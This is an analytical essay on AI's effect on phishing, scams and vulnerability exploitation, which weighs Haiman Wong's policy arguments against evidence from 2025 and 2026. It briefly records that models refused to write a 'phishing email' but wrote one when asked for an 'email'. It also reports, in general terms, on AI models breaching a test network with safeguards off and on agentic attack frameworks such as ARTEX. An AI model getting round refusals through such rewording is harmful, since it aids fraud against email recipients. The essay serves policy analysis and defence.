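Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a defense, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models they had used to write the emails, to judge how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. If a filter did as well on the 1,000 AI-written messages, about 28 would get through, and at the same click rate about 15 people would click. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A model that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten, too many for any office to accept, could plausibly flag none of 18. The researchers concluded that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders.

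Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email". The researchers point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so a model that refused every such request would be useless for ordinary correspondence. This supports Wong's earlier warning about broad restrictions. Restricting what models may write to prevent phishing would burden honest users heavily and probably wouldn't stop many criminals.

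Phishing and spoofing were the most common type of complaint to the FBI in 2025, at 191,561, but accounted for only about 1% of reported losses. That share understates their importance, because phishing often leads to crimes that the FBI counts separately, such as business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated account to redirect payments. Victims lost $3 billion to business email compromise.

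### Protection that doesn't depend on spotting the fake

In March 2026, Schuman, Wong and Vitka asked the House to offer its members and staff voluntary help with securing their personal phones and accounts (*Testimony Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee on the Legislative Branch*). Attackers can use a staff member's social media posts to write a convincing spear-phishing email, and someone who reuses a password at work may give attackers a way into official systems. The testimony covers AI in one sentence, about emerging technologies making threats more potent.

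The remedies are password managers, hardware security keys and training. A hardware security key is a small device that completes a login only on the website where its owner registered it. If a staff member believes a fake email and types a password into a fake page, the attacker gets the password but still can't log in, whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Microsoft, which sells login systems, reports that requiring a second proof of identity besides the password (multifactor authentication) blocks more than 99% of attempts to get in with stolen credentials.

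This is probably the best-supported recommendation in the three texts, and it is cheap. It wouldn't have helped Guerrero, though, because nobody broke into his account and he sent the money himself.

### A deepfake at the job interview

Wong and Melear write that scammers use deepfake voices to impersonate people their victims trust, but none of the three texts describes a particular deepfake fraud. In one well-documented case, North Korean workers get remote technology jobs at Western companies under false identities and earn money for the regime. According to CSIS, the workers make profile photos with AI image tools and use deepfake software to hide their faces in video interviews. Once hired, they use coding assistants to hold three or four jobs at once. OpenAI has confirmed that workers in the scheme used its models for coding assignments and interview preparation.

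Employers use video interviews partly to check that the applicant is the person in the documents. In this fraud, a deepfake defeats that check, which a phone script can't do. AI also helps the worker keep the job, which increases the income from each successful deception.

A footnote in Wong's essay links to a Justice Department announcement about North Korea's remote workers, but Wong uses it to support a sentence about stolen cryptocurrency and doesn't mention deepfakes. The scheme would have been better evidence for the essay's claims about AI than Guerrero's story. The scheme's size is less certain than its methods. CSIS credits the operation with about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but that figure probably includes thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, because salaries could hardly add up to that much.

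### Three ways to catch a scam

Wong and Melear describe scam defenses for use while the scammer is still talking to the victim, when the victim pays, and after the money is gone.

For the first, a bank can adopt the behavior-based detection that security teams use on networks, tracking each customer's payees, payment amounts, login times and typing rhythm, and pausing payments that look unusual. Typing rhythm and login times help when a thief has taken over an account, but not when the real customer is following a scammer's instructions. In Guerrero's case, the useful signals would have been the size and repetition of the payments. Even those are ambiguous, because people sometimes spend $40,000 on a roof or a grandchild's tuition.

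Wong and Melear's examples mostly concern problems other than customers being tricked into paying scammers. Visa scores each of its 300 billion yearly transactions on more than 500 features to block criminals who guess card numbers by trying many combinations. The US Treasury used AI and machine learning to help prevent or recover more than $4 billion in "fraudulent and improper payments", but improper payments include the government's own mistakes. Neither example shows how often AI stops a customer from paying a scammer.

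A warning during the call addresses the deception itself. Google has introduced software that runs on the phone, listens for patterns typical of scams and alerts the user, without sending the conversation elsewhere. Demanding taxes before releasing a prize is an old trick, so the software should recognize it whether the caller's voice is real or cloned. Wong argues that a pause of even a few seconds can break the urgency that scammers rely on. That is plausible for a single hurried payment, but Wong cites no trial that measured it, and Guerrero made repeated payments without telling his family. A scammer can also coach the victim to ignore the alert. Waiting a day and calling a relative would probably help more than an on-screen alert.

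AI tools help investigators trace cryptocurrency after scammers have stolen it. Many cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, and scammers try to hide the money by splitting it among many wallets. The tools help investigators recognize which wallets belong together and follow the money to an exchange, where a court can order a seizure. Wong and Melear report that federal investigators used such tools in 2025 to seize more than $225 million connected to investment fraud, about 3% of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud that year. Wong acknowledges in the essay that victims rarely get their money back.

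### Who should bear the loss

Wong's policy proposals mostly concern coordination. In the essay, Wong supports two bills that Congress had not passed when the essay was published. The TRAPS Act would create a task force of federal agencies and industry representatives, and the GUARD Act would let police spend existing grants on fraud investigators and tracing software. Wong and Melear also want banks to be able to share suspected scams in real time with one another, law enforcement, and social media and dating sites. This could make scams much easier to detect, since neither a bank nor a dating site can see both the scammer's messages and the victim's payment. A July 2026 report by the House Financial Services Committee (2026) has sections on better information sharing and on flexibility for financial institutions, both close to what Wong wants.

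Wong opposes making banks reimburse customers who were tricked into sending money. US law already makes banks bear most of the loss when a thief uses a customer's account without permission, but generally not when the customer authorizes the payment. Wong argues that the deception begins on social media and phone networks and reaches the bank only at the end, so making banks pay would leave the earlier stages unchanged. Wong also argues that banks would concentrate on complying with the rule instead of finding better ways to prevent scams. Wong adds that banks already have strong incentives to protect customers and have invested heavily in doing so.

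Wong's point about the chain is right and is a good reason not to put the whole burden on banks. The claim about incentives is weaker. A bank may lose a customer's goodwill after a scam, but it usually doesn't lose the money. Wong offers no data that liability makes prevention worse, and one source in this part of the essay is the journal of the American Bankers Association, which represents the banks that would have to pay.

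Guerrero's story is the best reply to Wong. His credit union could see the repeated large withdrawals, and his two daughters were listed on the account. When one daughter asked why nobody had raised an alarm, the credit union replied that Guerrero could spend his savings as he liked. It didn't need AI to notice the pattern, but it had little financial reason to act on it. If it had stood to lose $180,000, it would have had a strong reason to delay the second or third payment and call the daughters. Liability for unauthorized card charges is probably one reason the card industry built such elaborate fraud detection.

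Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of scam, up to a limit. The cost is split between the bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it. This split addresses part of Wong's objection, because the receiving bank opened the account that the scammer used and so was involved earlier in the scam.

If banks had to reimburse victims, they would block more legitimate payments, some customers would make false claims, and a small credit union might turn away elderly people it considered risky. There is also evidence that a country can reduce fraud without requiring reimbursement. NAPSA (2025), an American association of adult protective services, found that reported losses since 2022 had fallen 35% in Australia and risen 61% in the United States. Australia made scams a national priority in 2022 and put a minister in charge, but had no general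 rule that banks must repay victims. Scammers in both countries could use the same AI tools, so the comparison gives some support to Wong's emphasis on coordination, though changes in how people report scams may explain some of the difference.

Lawmakers could also divide liability among the banks, phone companies and online platforms that failed to take reasonable precautions. That would reach the earlier parts of the chain, as Wong rightly wants, and give each company a reason to pay for the detection tools that Wong and Melear recommend.

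## 2026: the argument tested against newer evidence

By July 2026 the R Street Institute's staff page for Haiman Wong described Wong as a former fellow, and Wong seems to have published nothing on AI and security since leaving. Wong's former colleagues at the institute wrote about that year's events, but the views they expressed are their own. The events bear on Wong's claims that AI's value to defenders should count alongside its help to attackers, and that broad restrictions on AI would burden defenders more than attackers.

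### The race between exploit and patch

Most of the new evidence concerns vulnerabilities, and the harm a vulnerability does depends on four steps: someone finds the flaw, someone writes an exploit for it, the software's maker releases a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs the patch. An attacker needs only the first two steps, while thousands of separate organizations have to install the patch. A hospital, for example, may have to test it with its other systems and then find a night when it can restart them.

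If an attacker finds the flaw first, it is a zero-day and the maker starts behind. If the maker finds it first, the release of the patch starts a second race, because an attacker can compare the new version of the program with the old one and work out what was wrong. Suppose this takes a skilled person 14 days, and a company takes 30 days to install the patch. In this invented example, counting from the day of the patch, AI changes the company's exposure as follows:

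| Situation | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled person writes the exploit | Day 14 | Day 30 | 16 |
| AI writes the exploit | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 |
| AI writes the exploit, but the company patches within hours | Day 1 | Day 0 | 0 |

AI may also have helped the maker find the flaw months earlier, which is useful because an attacker might otherwise have found it first. But the company benefits only when it installs the patch, while an attacker who builds an exploit faster can use it the same day. And if AI finds ten times as many flaws, the company has ten times as many patches to test.

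Defenders were patching too slowly long before AI. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in less than ten minutes, about six months after Microsoft released a patch. Lawfare cites the case in predicting that defenders will soon struggle to patch tens of thousands of flaws that AI has discovered.

Vulnerability discovery has sped up. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that three security veterans, including Kevin Mandia and Alex Stamos, said in March 2026 that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. By November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, was citing single updates that fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities, and more than a thousand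 that the Linux kernel project had patched in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, though he didn't say how many of the patched vulnerabilities AI had found.

Organizations have not kept up with installing patches. According to the NCSC's annual report, even hackers with links to governments often got in through flaws that victims hadn't patched in time, although a patch was available. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting such flaws by 2027.

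### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual hacking ability, and decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organizations, later about 200, through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. In June it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against the most advanced cyber uses. These details come from the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*, a June 2026 article by Ed Tarnowski that criticizes the approach.

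Glasswing is close to the "differential access" that the Foundation for American Innovation had proposed, and it is a good test of the weakest step in Wong's argument. A broad restriction may burden defenders more than attackers, but Glasswing's restriction is meant to burden attackers more.

Its success depends partly on what the model adds. Tarnowski cites scores on CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. This task is closer to writing an exploit than to discovering a flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Anthropic's earlier public model, Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%, so the new model failed about half as often.

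Attackers need exploits more than defenders do. A defender mostly needs to know where the flaw is and how to repair it, though a working exploit helps prove that a reported flaw is serious and should be fixed first. One benchmark can't settle whether Mythos Preview's advantage is mainly in exploitation. If it is, keeping the model from the public probably hinders attackers more than defenders, at least while nothing similar is available elsewhere. That would be a reason not to extend Wong's claim about broad restrictions to selective access.

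Glasswing, however, was one company's choice, and Wong and Pugh were warning about laws and regulations. A federal decision in June fits their warning better. According to Tarnowski, it barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic paused the rollout of both, which also delayed American organizations that were waiting for access. Wong and Pugh's January 2025 explainer lacked this kind of example.

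### The defenders who have to wait

Tarnowski objects that attackers will carry on whether or not American companies delay public access, and that every month of delay leaves banks, hospitals and utilities without the best tools. Tarnowski thinks that the debate should be about who gets powerful models first, and that staged access is a poor way to protect people from flaws already in the software.

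The main evidence that attackers don't need Mythos Preview comes from Aisle, a startup that sells vulnerability repair. Aisle gave cheap open models the code in which Mythos Preview had found its best-known flaws. All eight models tested detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a related system. Tarnowski concludes that open models at least match Mythos at finding certain flaws.

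That is true, but the models were given code that somebody already knew to be faulty. Finding the right few hundred lines among millions is a large part of the work, as it was for Google's Big Sleep agent, which also started from a point that people had helped choose. The result also doesn't show how often the same models would raise a false alarm over harmless code, or whether they could turn the flaw into a working attack.

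There is also a tension in Tarnowski's case. If open models are as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, a bank outside Glasswing can use them too and loses little by waiting. If they are much worse, the bank loses a lot, but the delay also keeps a valuable tool from attackers. Tarnowski could reply that an attacker with a mediocre tool has to find only one way in, whereas the bank has to find them all and so needs the better tool. This is a fair point, and it means that some excluded defenders do lose from the delay.

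How much organizations lose by not having access to Mythos Preview depends on whose code they run. When a Glasswing member patches its widely used software, the patches also protect a small hospital that has never had access to the model. But the hospital has to install them, which Mythos Preview can't do for it, and they don't fix its custom programs or a badly configured server. Giving the hospital the model earlier would help with the custom software, but an IT department too understaffed to keep up with its current patches would mostly get a longer list of flaws to fix.

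### How long a head start lasts

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published results that suggest how quickly other models catch up. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier ranges, a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

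The institute spent five months building the range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all eleven runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models this way. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended. So the test shows that these models can find a complicated way through a fairly well-defended network when nobody responds, but not that they could do it unnoticed at a real company. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*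 (2026) includes the same warning and adds that such attacks would probably be detectable.

The institute's work suggests that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects open models to have comparable hacking ability during 2027. In the 2025 study of open-source AI, Wong cited an average gap of 5 to 22 months. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but if the gap has shrunk, a restriction can now provide less time than before.

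A few months is enough for a software maker to find and fix many flaws with a model that attackers don't have, and for a company that installs patches within 30 days to apply the fixes. No delay is long enough to protect an old system that nobody maintains. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, came to a similar view in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). The experts they convened thought that controlled access might slow the spread of offensive abilities, but was unlikely to hold for long. That partly vindicates Wong, since a restriction mainly burdens the people who obey it once others can get around it. But defenders can use the time before that happens.

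### What the attack reports count

On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which a language model operates hacking tools and selects the next step. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed their low cost to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and adjusted immediately after a failed attempt. However, the agency had seen no new kind of weakness and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

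This is direct evidence of AI's role, because the agency identified the tools. But the agency gave no number of incidents. It also described the frameworks as noisy, meaning easy to detect, so quieter uses of AI may be missing. A rise in attacks that use AI also doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in total attacks, since some existing attackers may have switched tools. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that patches had reached record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, officials still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries. The later statement may reflect incidents that took weeks to investigate.

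The FBI warned on December 5 of campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau did not name the attackers or the agencies they attacked. A few days earlier, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. Neither statement is enough to calculate a trend. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the warning establishes that the attacks happen in several countries and sectors, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

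The security company CrowdStrike reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. CSIS cautions that most of these attacks used existing methods. The category also describes the attacker, not the attack, so the count could rise simply because more groups have started to use AI for something.

The history of ARTEX, the framework at the center of the British and American warnings, is more informative than these counts. Its makers released it in July as an open-source tool for testing one's own defenses, and attackers were abusing it by August. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 7,596 of them, about 90%, first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but withdrawing the tool didn't stop it from spreading, as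 one would expect from Wong's argument, because anyone can copy the software.

In 2024 the working group listed red-teaming with AI among the benefits for defenders. It does benefit them, but attackers now use the same program. It is therefore right to count the defensive value of red-teaming tools alongside their risk. The balance depends on whether a network's owners run the tool and fix what it finds before an attacker runs it.

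### Why attackers can automate first

David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, gave the clearest account of this in September. An attacker's program gets an unmistakable signal of whether an exploit worked. If it fails, the attacker usually loses little and tries again. Defenders have no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defense worked or that nobody attacked. They also make changes to systems that people are using, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down a business as thoroughly as a hacker can, so someone has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it.

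The National Academies' experts make a similar comparison. AI can reduce the time and steps needed to scout a target, find flaws and deceive people. Checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches are harder to speed up, because they involve several teams and mistakes have serious consequences. For this reason, the experts expect AI to favor attackers in the near term. They think it could later favor defenders, if organizations run discovery, patching, detection and response as one continuous process rather than as occasional separate tasks. They also say there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities, so both forecasts are informed opinion. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), one of the experts, former Microsoft engineer Paul England, described the central task as shortening the time between the period that favors attackers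 and the one that could favor defenders.

The NCSC argues in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the network, can put sensors in it, can change it and can decide what behavior is acceptable there. An attacker has to discover all that from outside. Learned-behavior detection, one of the uses the working group described in 2024, should therefore work well against noisy AI tools. The agency adds that the advantage depends on investment and disciplined use. The report doesn't really contradict NCSC official Chismon, who was describing what defenders can safely automate now.

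Project DROMOS, a four-week British government pilot that officials then extended to live government networks, used advanced AI to find "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. This is better evidence of AI's defensive value than most of what Wong could cite in 2025, though it doesn't show how many problems were fixed or whether any attacks were prevented. The government has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks. Chismon warned organizations not to wait for such defenses.

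For now, Chismon's team suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and by how critical the system is. Wong and Saade had similarly advised limiting an agent's permissions and keeping a way to undo its actions. The FBI now recommends a similar mix of automatic containment of attacks and human approval of payments, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI also published 102 internet addresses and other traces of ARTEX that defenders can look for using traditional signature matching.

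The National Academies' experts differ from Wong most clearly on incentives. They observe that security on the early internet lagged until large incidents led to reporting rules, cyber insurance and better software practices, and they consider regulation one way to get companies to act sooner this time. Britain plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Wong has mostly preferred voluntary guidelines, but organizations have had such guidelines on installing patches for decades, and the hackers in the NCSC's report still got in through vulnerabilities that organizations had not patched.
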